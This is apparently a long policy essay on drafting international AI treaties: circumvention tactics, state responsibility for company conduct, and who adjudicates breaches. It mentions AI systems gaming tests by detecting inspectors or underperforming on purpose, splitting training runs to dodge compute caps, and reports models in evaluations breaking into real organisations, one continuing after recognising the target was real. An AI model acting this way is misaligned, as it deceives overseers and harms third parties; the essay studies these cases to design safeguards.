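In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. According to the law firm Simpson Thacher (2023), the rule covered a chip only if it exceeded both a limit on processing performance and a limit of 600 gigabytes per second on interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, then offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 chip with a bandwidth of 400, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Creates New Supercomputer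 Chip For Chinese Market*. A spokesperson said that the A800 met the government's "clear test" and that nobody could program it to exceed the limit (Euronews (2022)). Nvidia also adapted its next chip, the H100, and relabelled it for China, according to Fortune (2023). None of this was illegal, because Nvidia had designed to the limit the government published.

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed American emissions tests because their software could recognise a test, for instance from the position of the steering wheel, and ran the pollution controls fully only under test conditions. On the road, some models emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving the cars with portable instruments on board, and in 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide contained the software. An AI company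 could do something similar by tightening a model's filters whenever a request came from an inspector's account. A model could also game tests without the company's help, by deliberately underperforming on them.

### Changing the product, the approval or the meaning

When a ban lists what it forbids, a manufacturer can make something almost the same that is not on the list. In 2011, police in Charlottesville, Virginia, investigated a video store that sold "bath salts", powders with effects like those of cocaine. One of the chemicals in them, methylone, has one more oxygen atom and two fewer hydrogen atoms than the drug MDMA, and was not yet on the federal drug lists. The supplier, Stephen McFadden, often labelled his products "not for human consumption", wording he borrowed from the law on such drugs, according to the court opinion reproduced by FindLaw. The lists of nerve agents had the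 same weakness before and after states added the Novichoks.

Other rules allow an activity if a person approves it, and the approval can become a formality. Many American states require a doctor to review a health insurance claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna used a computer system to reject more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account. If it is accurate, the doctors' approval gave patients very little protection. The Future Society reports that participants at the Athens Roundtable expected the same problem with military AI, because it will always be hard to verify whether a person has reviewed a machine's recommendation or merely approved it.

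Two governments can also sign the same text and interpret it differently. In September 2026 Tianjiao Jiang, a security scholar at Fudan University, urged the United States and China to agree on a definition of "meaningful human control". Otherwise, he warned, both could use the phrase to justify different levels of machine autonomy, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. For example, both militaries could sincerely say that a human was in control even if one required an officer to approve every target and the other let a machine choose targets within an area and time period that an officer had approved.

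Jiang described a risk, not a violation. But Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had already endorsed the principle of human control over the use of nuclear weapons in 2024, and The Straits Times quotes another researcher who sees signs that both countries are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear-related systems. The two countries may therefore have to decide fairly soon what "control" means.

### Anthropic's change to its own pledge

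A company that writes its own red line can also change it. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Earlier versions promised that the company would not train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the version of 24 February 2026 dropped this language, which had implied a promise to pause.

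Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons. Its capability thresholds had turned out to be much more ambiguous than it expected. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. The political climate had also turned against regulation, and a single company might be unable to meet the requirements for the most capable models. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND's finding that the highest level of security for model weights is "currently not possible".

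Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues mainly that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may become less safe. Anthropic still commits to delaying development if necessary when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That commitment lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

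Anthropic published and explained the change, so it would be unfair to treat it as a trick like Volkswagen's. The company says it could have defined the higher safety levels so that compliance was easy, but that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy. The pledge was also weaker than many people thought. Williams and Freund note that a footnote in the previous version already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. They conclude that admitting the constraints is better than leaving in place a promise the company would not keep, though they worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse.

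A smaller revision is closer to the kind of change a treaty should guard against. In May 2025, the month it first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic narrowed their security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee trying to steal the weights. Anthropic said the models' capabilities did not warrant this protection. That may well be true, but an outsider would find it easier to believe if someone else had made the decision.

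A treaty would bind competitors too, so the argument about competition would no longer apply, but the tests would be just as ambiguous. The treaty's drafters should also let companies propose changes to thresholds but not adopt them.

### The same methods in AI development

A treaty might cap training at 10^24 operations. A developer could use 9 × 10^23, save the weights, and train them further in a new project with another 9 × 10^23. Neither project exceeds the cap, but the final model has had 1.8 times the permitted training.

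A developer can also move a capability out of the model. If inspectors test only the weights, the developer can leave specialised chemical knowledge out of the model and put it in a database that the finished product searches. The model then passes inspection, although customers still get the capability.

Renaming an activity is even easier. A laboratory barred from running "AI research without human involvement" could call the same work automated software maintenance. McFadden's labels had the same purpose, and in both cases an adjudicator should look at what the product or work does. A label that copies the wording of a ban may even help the prosecution, because it suggests that its author had read the law.

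Exemptions for national security are the hardest to police. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a treaty had a similar exemption, a company could continue a forbidden project by moving it into a defence contract. The Future Society reports that participants expect governments and companies to cite national security to argue that superficial human oversight is enough. Participants also warned that countries may add their own exceptions when they turn an international agreement into national law.

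A drafter could limit the exemption to secrecy. A government could keep the details of a military project from other states, but it would still have to declare the facility and admit inspectors with security clearance. That would make it harder to hide a commercial project in a defence ministry, but governments would resist it because it would create some risk of leaks from legitimate defence work.

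### Clauses against circumvention

American law had banned "defeat devices" long before the Volkswagen scandal. The ban covers equipment or software that makes emission controls less effective in normal driving, with exceptions such as protecting the engine from damage. Volkswagen's cars were therefore illegal even though they met the emissions limit in the laboratory.

Such a clause has exceptions because engineers sometimes have good reasons to vary how a system works, but companies can stretch those reasons. European law has a similar exception for engine protection, and some carmakers relied on it to reduce pollution controls in cool weather. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that software which fully ran the controls only between 15 and 33 degrees Celsius was a defeat device, since much of Europe is colder than that for much of the year.

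For AI, the equivalent would be a ban on making a system behave more safely because it is under test. This would cover a filter that detects inspectors. But developers also treat users differently for legitimate reasons, such as when they switch off safeguards for safety testers or give approved security teams a less restricted model. The clause would need to exempt such differences when developers declare them, and inspectors would have to test the ordinary product through accounts that the developer can't identify as theirs.

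A more general clause might forbid any arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid the treaty. It would cover methods nobody has thought of yet, but it could also punish developers for complying. A developer that stops training at 9.9 × 10^23 operations because the cap is 10^24 is doing what the drafters wanted. The clause should therefore apply only to arrangements that preserve the danger the cap was meant to prevent. Splitting a training run into parts that each stay below the cap would count, because the developer still ends up with the fully trained model, but stopping early would not.

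### Counting related activities together

When the United States revised its chip rule in October 2023, it stopped using interconnect bandwidth as a criterion. A chip now needed a licence if it exceeded either the old performance threshold or a new limit on performance density, which is processing performance divided by the chip's area. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* describes the new limit as a way to "preempt future workarounds". One such workaround, according to Mondaq, was to buy many smaller chips that together matched a restricted one.

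Performance density works as a measure because splitting a chip into smaller ones doesn't change it. In round numbers, a chip with a performance of 4,000 and an area of 800 square millimetres has a density of 5. If the manufacturer makes four chips a quarter of that size, each has a performance of 1,000, but the density is still 5.

Drafters can get the same effect for training runs by counting all the computation that has gone into a set of weights, regardless of who supplied it or what they called the project. In the example above, the second project would then total 1.8 × 10^24 operations and exceed the cap. But this rule would also catch a hospital that downloads a published model just below the cap and trains it briefly on medical records. Ignoring additions of less than 1 percent would exempt the hospital, but a developer could then double the total with about 70 successive additions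 of just under 1 percent each. A better exemption would cover a small total amount of added computation, shared by everyone who works on the model and has no connection to the original developer.

Someone then has to decide who is connected. The revised American rule also looked at ownership, requiring a licence to export controlled chips to any company anywhere whose ultimate parent was headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. This stops a Chinese firm from buying through a foreign branch, but it also delays sales to subsidiaries with ordinary businesses. It is similarly difficult to decide which tools to count as part of an AI system. If inspectors count a model together with every database it can consult, the publisher of a chemistry reference work might unknowingly become part of a weapons system. Counting only tools that the developer supplies or recommends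 would protect the publisher, but a developer could then stay silent and let customers find the database themselves.

### Analogue clauses and the McFadden case

Officials ordinarily add drugs to the federal lists through public rulemaking, as the US Supreme Court noted in *McFadden v. United States* (2015). Until they do, the Federal Analogue Act of 1986 treats an unlisted chemical as a banned drug if it is meant for human consumption and is "substantially similar" to a drug on either of the two strictest lists. The definition separates similar chemical structure and similar effect on the nervous system with "or", but the government accepted in McFadden's case that it had to prove both. The effect could be real, claimed or intended. If a similar effect alone were enough, the Act might cover strong caffeine pills.

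The Act makes changing a few atoms much less profitable, but it also makes the law less certain. In a brief supporting McFadden, an association of defence lawyers argued that appeals courts used markedly different tests for structural similarity and that scientists had no consensus on the question (NACDL's *McFadden v. United States* (2015)). The association was arguing for one side, but a chemist developing a new stimulant medicine could reasonably share its concern.

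The Supreme Court addressed a separate question, what the seller had to know. A jury had convicted McFadden on nine counts after the trial judge told it, in effect, that he only had to know he was selling a substance with similar effects for people to consume. The Court held in June 2015 that this was not enough. Prosecutors must show either that the seller knew the substance was controlled, even if he did not know what it was, or that he knew the features that made it an analogue, even if he did not know the law. The Court sent the case back for the appeals court to decide whether the error had mattered. JURIST's *Supreme Court rules prosecutors must prove dealers knew synthetic drugs were illegal* (2015) observed that the ruling could make such convictions harder to win. But the Court noted that requiring knowledge makes a vague law less troubling, since it protects people who had no idea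 they were near the line.

An AI treaty could ban any model substantially similar to a forbidden one, but it should judge similarity by test results rather than structure. Further training can remove a dangerous skill while leaving the weights almost unchanged, and a completely different design can have the same skill. Even a clause based on test results would leave it unclear whether researchers may build weaker copies of dangerous models to study them.

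A knowledge requirement would also need adjusting, because an AI developer can stay ignorant by not running the test, whereas a drug seller usually knows what is in the packet. McFadden asked the trial court to treat deliberately avoiding knowledge as having it. A drafter should apply the same rule to AI developers and also require them to test.

### Revising the text and writing in its aims

Drafters who rely on revision close gaps only after someone has found them. The American government took a year to respond to the A800. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to fit the revised limits, and in April 2025 the government began to require a licence for that one too. Each revision stopped sales of a particular chip, but customers could buy it until then.

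Scheduled revision could shorten these delays, but announcing the date lets companies act before the rules change. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) rejected a long transition period partly for this reason, explaining that six months' notice of the 2022 rule would have let Chinese buyers acquire key equipment and stockpile parts. AI developers could similarly rush to publish model weights, which can't be withdrawn once they are public. Revising without notice avoids the rush but is hard on honest developers, who might be in breach by the end of a year-long project that was lawful when they started it.

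Drafters can also require people to achieve the rule's aim and leave the method open. Anthropic has moved toward this approach. It found that lists of required safeguards for future models were "overly rigid", and now recommends that developers make a strong argument that their systems will not cause catastrophic harm. Developers then have no threshold to stay under or list to design around. But Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment. Almost any ambitious project's compliance is uncertain until someone with authority accepts the argument, and a careless developer may sincerely believe its argument is strong.

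### Precision against coverage

A precise rule lets people work out how close to the danger they may go. A broad clause covers more of the dangerous cases, but also more of the harmless ones. A precise rule can also be so complex that people are unsure what it allows. One commenter on the American chip rule complained that its complexity would lead firms to "over-comply" and block legitimate exports. The Bureau of Industry and Security disagreed that only specialists could understand the rule, but simplified it anyway.

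How broad a rule should be, like where to set a numerical threshold, depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that out of 100 projects near a red line, 10 are dangerous. A precise rule catches 6 of the dangerous projects and 1 harmless one, while a broad clause catches 9 dangerous projects and 20 harmless ones. The broad clause therefore stops 3 more dangerous projects but also 19 more harmless ones. This is worthwhile only if missing a dangerous project does more than about six times as much harm as stopping a harmless one. That is more likely if the projects caught face a few weeks of review instead of a ban.

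The revised chip rule applies this idea to products designed to sit just below its limit. For certain chips in that range, exporters must notify the government, which has 25 days to decide whether the sale can go ahead or needs a licence. A treaty on AI could do the same:

> 1. No one may train a model with more than 10^24 operations, including those already spent on the weights it started from.
> 2. A developer must notify the inspectorate of any project below that limit if it knows the project is likely to match the test results of a model above the limit, or if it avoids finding out whether it is. The name of the project and the source of its tools make no difference.
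> 3. The inspectorate has 25 days to object. If it does not object, the developer may proceed and is not liable under this article for the project as described.

Paragraph 1 would cover the split training run, and paragraph 2 would cover the renamed project and the model with an outside database. An honest developer could get an answer before spending the money. The weak point is that a developer could decide its project isn't "likely" to match anything and notify nobody. The inspectorate could fine that developer for failing to notify, but only if it found the project.

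## What states would owe: a result or a reasonable effort

The duties in that clause fall on developers, but a treaty binds only the states that join it. Companies build most frontier models, so an international red line works only if governments are responsible for what those companies do. Drafters must choose whether a government is responsible whenever a company crosses the line, or only when the government failed to make a reasonable effort to prevent it.

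### When a company's act counts as a state's act

Courts usually start from the articles on state responsibility that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. Under these articles, a state does not answer for a company's conduct merely because the company is registered there. The commission wanted to limit responsibility to what a state does as an organisation, and to respect the autonomy of people who act on their own account. Articles 4 to 11 list the conduct that does count:

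| Article | Conduct that counts as the state's | Example with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Acts of any state organ, at any level of government | A public institute tests a model |
| 5 | Acts of a body that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority | A private firm runs border checks with AI |
| 6 | Acts of an organ on loan from another state | An ally lends a military cyber unit |
| 7 | Acts of organs and empowered bodies that exceed their authority or break their instructions | An officer uses a model against orders |
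| 8 | Acts on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | A ministry orders a company to hack a rival |
| 9 | Governmental acts by private people when the authorities are absent | Volunteers run a city's emergency systems after a collapse |
| 10 | Acts of rebels who become the new government | Rebels who used AI weapons win the war |
| 11 | Private acts that the state adopts as its own | A government endorses a company's hack and has it continue |

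An adjudicator would have to apply these rules to whoever runs an AI model. When Britain's AI Security Institute tested hacking agents in July 2026, the testing was the conduct of a state organ under Article 4. It would still have been state conduct under Article 7 if the staff had broken their own rules.

Article 8 covers less than it seems to, since it does not reach groups that a state merely supports. In July 1995, Bosnian Serb forces killed more than 7,000 Muslim men at Srebrenica. According to the International Court of Justice's *Summary of the Judgment of 26 February 2007* (2007), Serbia was giving the Bosnian Serb authorities considerable military and financial support. The Court still did not treat the massacre as Serbia's own act, because the evidence did not show that Serbia had directed or controlled it. By the same reasoning, an AI company's break-ins do not become a government's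 own acts just because the government subsidises the company and buys its products.

Under these rules alone, a company could cross a red line without its home state breaching anything. A separate duty to prevent covers such cases. The International Law Commission gives the example of private individuals who seize an embassy. The host state is not responsible for the seizure itself, but it is responsible for its own failure to act if it did not take the necessary steps to protect the building.

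International law may already contain a duty of this kind. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, which concerned mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that no state may knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. But a government rarely knows that a company has misconfigured a test, so this duty would not cover many AI incidents.

### What courts have required of states

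A courier who promises to deliver a parcel owes a result, while a doctor owes proper treatment but not a cure. International lawyers call the first an obligation of result and the second an obligation of conduct. Courts have mostly treated duties to prevent harm as obligations of conduct.

The Srebrenica case, *Application of the Convention on the Prevention and Punishment of the Crime* (2007), is the leading example. The International Court of Justice ruled that Serbia had violated its duty to prevent the genocide, even though the killings were not Serbia's own act. The Court held that a state must use "all means reasonably available" to prevent genocide, but need not succeed. Law Times' *Responsibility of states for genocide crimes* explains that a state breaches the duty only if it manifestly fails to use those means. Serbia had strong influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and could not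 show that it had used that influence.

Serbia could not have excused itself by proving that its efforts would have failed, because the efforts of several states together might have succeeded. This reasoning matters for AI because governments often argue that restraint by one country is pointless while others continue.

Two other parts of the judgment are less helpful to victims. The Court held that a state, however reckless, breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide occurs. It also awarded no compensation, because Bosnia had not shown that action by Serbia would have prevented the massacre.

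In the Pulp Mills case (2010), Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised mills on the river between them. The Court held that due diligence requires a state to adopt suitable rules, enforce them with vigilance and assess serious cross-border risks in advance. It found that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties by not notifying Argentina through their joint river commission before authorising the mills. But Argentina failed to prove that Uruguay had breached its duty to prevent pollution. A state can therefore breach a duty to take a specific step even if nobody can prove that it allowed harm.

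A company may mine the deep seabed only if a state sponsors it. In 2011, the seabed chamber of the law of the sea tribunal held that the sponsor must adopt and enforce suitable laws but does not have to guarantee the company's behaviour. A sponsor that ignores plausible signs of a risk fails in its duty, even if the science is uncertain.

In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice called the diligence required of states "stringent". It also confirmed that a state that fails to regulate private polluters is responsible for that failure, whether or not the pollution itself can be attributed to the state.

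### What makes the duty stricter

**Knowledge.** The more certain scientists are that serious harm will occur, the more a state must do. Ignorance is a limited excuse because the Court also requires states to seek the information they need, as far as their means allow. A government that hosts frontier developers could not avoid the duty by failing to find out what their models can do.

**Capacity.** A rich state with skilled officials must do more than a poor one. If a cheap technical fix is available, the Court expects states to use it. In the genocide case, the relevant capacity was influence over the killers, and the Court noted that the convention's wording does not limit its main duties by territory. A similar duty for AI could bind both a developer's home state and the state where the developer rents a data centre.

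The Court judges the gravity of a risk by considering the probability and severity of harm together. A state could therefore have to do more about a small chance of an engineered pandemic than about a large chance of a stolen password.

These factors can conflict. If less capable states owe less, companies have a reason to move to them. The seabed chamber worried about "sponsoring States of convenience" and held that rich and poor sponsors generally have the same obligations. The climate opinion gives more weight to differences in capacity, although the Court said that limited means justify neither undue delay nor a general exemption.

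The climate opinion is not binding, and its "stringent" standard of diligence does not automatically apply to AI. The Court relied on decades of research and called the risk to the climate indisputably established. Scientists have no comparable agreement about loss of control over AI. States that want stringent diligence for AI should therefore write it into the treaty.

### The case for each duty

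Under a duty of result, an adjudicator asks only whether someone under the state's jurisdiction crossed the line. The state can't defend itself with a well-written law that nobody enforced. A rival government doesn't have to prove what officials knew or why they hesitated, facts that are usually secret. The state remains free to choose its methods and has a strong incentive to choose ones that work.

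Governments have accepted something close to this for spacecraft. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 makes states internationally responsible for private space activities as well as their own. Under a 1972 convention, a launching state must pay for damage its space objects do on the ground, however careful it was. After a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite crashed in northern Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union paid Canada 3 million Canadian dollars. But private companies launched almost nothing when governments agreed to these rules, so governments gave up little by agreeing. The convention also requires payment for damage without making the launch unlawful.

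The argument for a duty of conduct, which requires reasonable effort rather than a result, is that no government controls every laboratory. Under a duty of result, one careless start-up could put a state with excellent inspectors in breach, and a state with no inspectors could comply by luck. Governments that expect to be in breach through no fault of their own will refuse to join, insist on very loose red lines or hide incidents. They can accept and fulfil a duty of conduct.

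In the climate opinion, the Court said that neither a duty of conduct nor a duty of result is always more demanding, and that the two often coexist. The main drawback of a duty of conduct is that the dispute moves to what was reasonable. The Court maintains that judges can determine this objectively, but concedes that applying the factors may be complex. Until a judge has ruled, two governments can each sincerely believe that they have complied.

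### Anthropic's three breaches

A real incident illustrates the difference. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face on 21 July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own hacking tests for similar events. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into three real organisations during six test runs, the earliest in April.

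Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which supplied the test environment, the models did have access. Anthropic's standard safeguards were off.

- Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company whose name matched a real website. In four runs, it broke into the real company, taking login details and reaching a database with several hundred rows of live data. It recognised each time that the system was real, and carried on.
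- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library. It was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, whose stolen login details Claude used to get further in.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.

Anthropic found all three incidents by 24 July and notified the organisations on 27 July, though it had not yet reached one of them when it published its account. The two it reached had not noticed anything. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment.

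Suppose a treaty barred AI systems from entering computers in another country without permission, and suppose at least one victim was outside the United States. Anthropic has not said where the victims are.

Under a duty of result, the United States would have been in breach from the first foreign break-in. The misunderstanding with Irregular would be irrelevant, as would the small number of failures. Six bad runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. For a 95 percent chance of no bad runs among that many independent runs, the failure rate would have to be about 1 in 2.7 million, more than a hundred times lower. That standard would seem unreasonable if the failures were independent, but all six had a common cause, and properly disconnecting the test machines would have prevented them.

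A duty of conduct requires a longer inquiry into what the American government should have done by April. It had ample capacity to act, since PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) describes Anthropic as a San Francisco company, within easy reach of American regulators. The precautions would also have taken little effort. Anthropic says that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests live could have prevented the breaches or made them less likely. A diligent government could have required both.

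The United States could reply that no such accident was publicly known in April, that the actual damage was modest and that governments normally leave network settings to engineers. It could also cite California's SB 53, because Article 4 treats the acts of a territorial unit such as California as acts of the country. But SB 53 requires developers to publish risk policies and report incidents, and it doesn't require a check that a test network is isolated.

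I expect adjudicators would disagree about April, but the American defence would have been much weaker by the end of July. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler wrote in *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern but show that the risk is "no longer hypothetical". From then on, diligence would probably have required the government to make every developer check its test networks immediately.

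A victim's government might have a better chance of winning compensation than Bosnia did. The Court requires a sufficiently direct and certain link between a state's failure and the damage. Anthropic's statement about the missing checks is good evidence of such a link.

### A combined form

A treaty can use a strict duty where the state has full control and a duty of effort where it does not:

> 1. No state may operate an AI system that enters computers in another state without permission. This covers the state's organs, anyone who exercises its authority, and anyone who acts on its instructions or under a contract with it.
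> 2. Each state shall use all means reasonably available to prevent everyone else under its jurisdiction or control from doing so.
> 3. At a minimum, each state shall (a) license developers of models that have a capability listed in the Annex; (b) require tests of these models before release and, before any hacking test, an independent check that the network is isolated; (c) require developers to report an unauthorised entry within 72 hours of discovering it, and inform the affected state within another 72 hours; and (d) admit the treaty's inspectors.
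> 4. A state that omits a step in paragraph 3 is in breach even if no harm follows. A state that takes every step may still breach paragraph 2.

Paragraph 1 follows the genocide judgment, in which the Court reasoned that a duty to prevent genocide by others must also forbid the state from committing it. The reference to contracts goes further than Article 8 so that a government can't avoid the ban by hiring a company and letting it decide the details.

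The steps in paragraph 3 are small obligations of result. As in Pulp Mills, an adjudicator can decide whether a state took them without deciding whether it did enough overall. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar example: developers must test whether a model widens access to weapons of mass destruction and reduce any unmanageable risk before large-scale deployment. The paper also suggests that a treaty could define a refusal to cooperate with verification as a violation in itself, which is the purpose of step (d).

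Under the clause, the United States would be in breach in the Anthropic case if it had not required the isolation check, regardless of what anyone thought reasonable in April. The reporting step would also have helped with the organisation that Anthropic could not reach, because the American government could have informed that organisation's government.

The British incident would be judged more harshly than Anthropic's, although the damage was no worse. The AI Security Institute is a state organ, so if one of its agents entered a foreigner's computer without permission, the United Kingdom would breach paragraph 1 however careful the institute's staff had been. The staff also had less excuse than Anthropic, because they deliberately gave agents internet access days after OpenAI's disclosure. Governments might respond by leaving dangerous tests to companies, whose mistakes would count against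 a state only under the paragraph that requires reasonable effort. A treaty could discourage this by limiting the consequences for a state that promptly reports its own accident.

Espionage is a bigger obstacle, because governments routinely break into one another's networks and few would give up using AI to do it. They might accept a narrower paragraph 1 that covers only break-ins no official ordered, which would still include those by runaway agents. An absolute ban on using AI to develop biological weapons should be easier to agree on, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids the weapons.

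States may also do no more than the minimum steps. Paragraph 4 is meant to prevent this, but a state that has taken every listed step will have a strong defence. In the climate opinion, the Court said that full compliance with the climate treaties suggests substantial compliance with the general duty to prevent harm. Baker and colleagues caution that even a perfectly verified technical rule may not achieve its policy aim. The list would need regular updates, and the same minimum should apply to every state, rich or poor, that hosts a listed developer. A country that can't afford inspectors could charge the developer for them.

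## Who decides, and on how much proof

A government accused of failing to prevent a break-in by an AI system will usually deny the accusation, and then someone has to decide whether it is true. That adjudicator needs access to the evidence, the expertise to understand it, enough independence for both sides to accept the decision, and the power to act on it. No existing body has all four for AI.

### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

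The simplest arrangement is for the parties to judge each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the ABM Treaty. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of each country, facing outwards, because a radar deep inland could also help guide interceptors. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory.

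The Soviet government replied that the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty allowed. The two sides discussed it in their Standing Consultative Commission, which had no inspectors or outside chair. Neither side could be outvoted, because they were the only members. In January 1984 the Reagan administration declared that the radar "almost certainly" violated the treaty, and a year later it dropped the qualifier. The Soviet government in turn complained about new American radars in Greenland and Britain. In 1987 it let three members of Congress visit the unfinished site as guests, but the dispute continued. It ended in October 1989, when the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation.

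Both governments had excellent experts, and the evidence was visible from space, yet the answer took six years and a Soviet leadership willing to give it. For AI, most of the evidence is in files and logs that no satellite can photograph. Consultation is still useful for misunderstandings, because a government can correct a mistake without admitting it publicly, but it works badly when one side is lying.

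### A technical staff under a political board

The IAEA and the OPCW separate finding the facts from deciding what to do about them. Inspectors collect evidence, the director-general reports it, and a board of governments votes.

In 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in Syria. Syria cleared the site, let IAEA inspectors visit once, in 2008, and refused further visits. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor that Syria should have declared. The next month, the IAEA's board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, and referred the case to the Security Council, which took no action. The inspectors reached a careful conclusion even though Syria had removed most of the evidence, but they could not make the Council act on it.

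The OPCW's inspectors could originally establish that someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who. A joint investigation with the UN named culprits until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. The following year, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to give the organisation the job of naming culprits, and it set up an Investigation and Identification Team. In April 2020 the team found "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syria's air force had used sarin and chlorine in March 2017. A year later the members voted 87 to 15 to suspend Syria's voting rights in the organisation, a mild penalty for using a nerve agent on people. The OPCW was able to act by majority vote, whereas a single veto had blocked the Security Council.

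### Courts and the Security Council

The International Court of Justice is more independent than a board of governments, and it publishes its reasons. But it needs the states' consent to hear a case, and it is slow. Bosnia filed its genocide case against Serbia in 1993 and received a judgment 14 years later, in 2007. Few AI models stay in use for a quarter of that time. Its judges also lack technical training, although they can appoint experts.

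The Security Council can impose sanctions that bind every state, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. Two of those members, the United States and China, are home to most of the leading AI developers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Council in September 2026 for common testing standards and stronger verification, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). At the same meeting, the United States opposed a global regulatory body.

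| Adjudicator | Expertise | Access to evidence | Independence | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The parties themselves | High | Whatever each side shows or spies out | None | Only by agreement |
| Technical staff and political board | High | Regular inspections, if the state cooperates | Staff mostly independent, board political | Findings, loss of membership rights, referral |
| International Court of Justice | Low without appointed experts | What the parties submit | High | Binding judgments, but no means to enforce them |
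| Security Council | Low | Can order investigations | Low | Binding sanctions, subject to veto |

A technical staff with a board looks like the best model for AI, provided the board decides by majority and the accused state has no vote on its own case. Governments would have to build it almost from scratch.

### Who judges AI companies now

Companies mostly judge themselves. On 24 September 2026, AI Safety Connect, together with The Future Society and the French Center for AI Safety, issued the *Statement on RSI 2026*, about recursive self-improvement (RSI), or AI that improves itself. The signatories complain that companies "set, measure, and judge their own limits". They want governments to turn those limits into a common threshold that outsiders verify. They also want an independent authority to make developers demonstrate that their most capable systems are safe, including systems used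 only inside the company.

The complaint is fair, as Anthropic's handling of its own doubling threshold showed. The developer knows the evidence best, so self-assessment has a place in any system. But a company that concludes it has crossed a red line may lose billions, which is a strong reason for someone else to check.

Government safety institutes have the expertise and no product to sell. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models from several developers, but it depends on their cooperation and cannot order any of them to stop. A developer that disliked an institute's conclusions could give it less access next time.

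Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company, with access to its internal models and records. Anthropic committed to admitting them in September, and OpenAI promised to do the same. They can see far more than testers who have only the finished product, but the company still controls what they may publish, as METR found when it examined Anthropic's data. AI Safety Connect wants auditors, not companies, to set the scope of tests and incident investigations, and wants them free to publish independently. It points to minimum conditions for embedded evaluators that more than 200 experts have signed. Even evaluators who meet those conditions could only report a breach, and someone else would have to act on it.

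The European Commission comes closest to being an adjudicator. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, require access to a model, evaluate the model itself or through independent experts, and order the developer to restrict the model's availability on the European market or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the EU's Court of Justice can review the fine. But the Commission regulates products on the European market, so a model that an American company uses only in its own American laboratory is largely beyond its reach, as is military AI. The US government would also be unlikely to accept the Commission as a neutral judge of American companies.

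### The White House accord's auditors

The accord that six American companies signed at the White House on 29 September relies on auditing. A company sets up internal controls, an internal team checks them, an outside auditor checks whether they work as intended, and a committee of the company's board oversees the reports. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the one-page document names no auditors, sets no detailed standards for what they must test, and designates no federal agency to supervise compliance.

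According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December to hire the outside auditor by 31 December 2026 and adopt minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They also aim to have the board committee review compliance by that date. The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have a minimum standard to audit against.

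The accord's auditors could find that a company's controls work as the company intended, even though its model has a capability that other countries consider intolerable. They would be right to approve the controls, because nobody has asked them whether the model crosses a red line. They could still become useful if the signatories wrote shared thresholds into the standards and let the auditors report to someone outside the company. The federal task force on AI that President Trump announced in October could recommend this. It has 120 days to write a report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

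### The channel between Washington and Beijing

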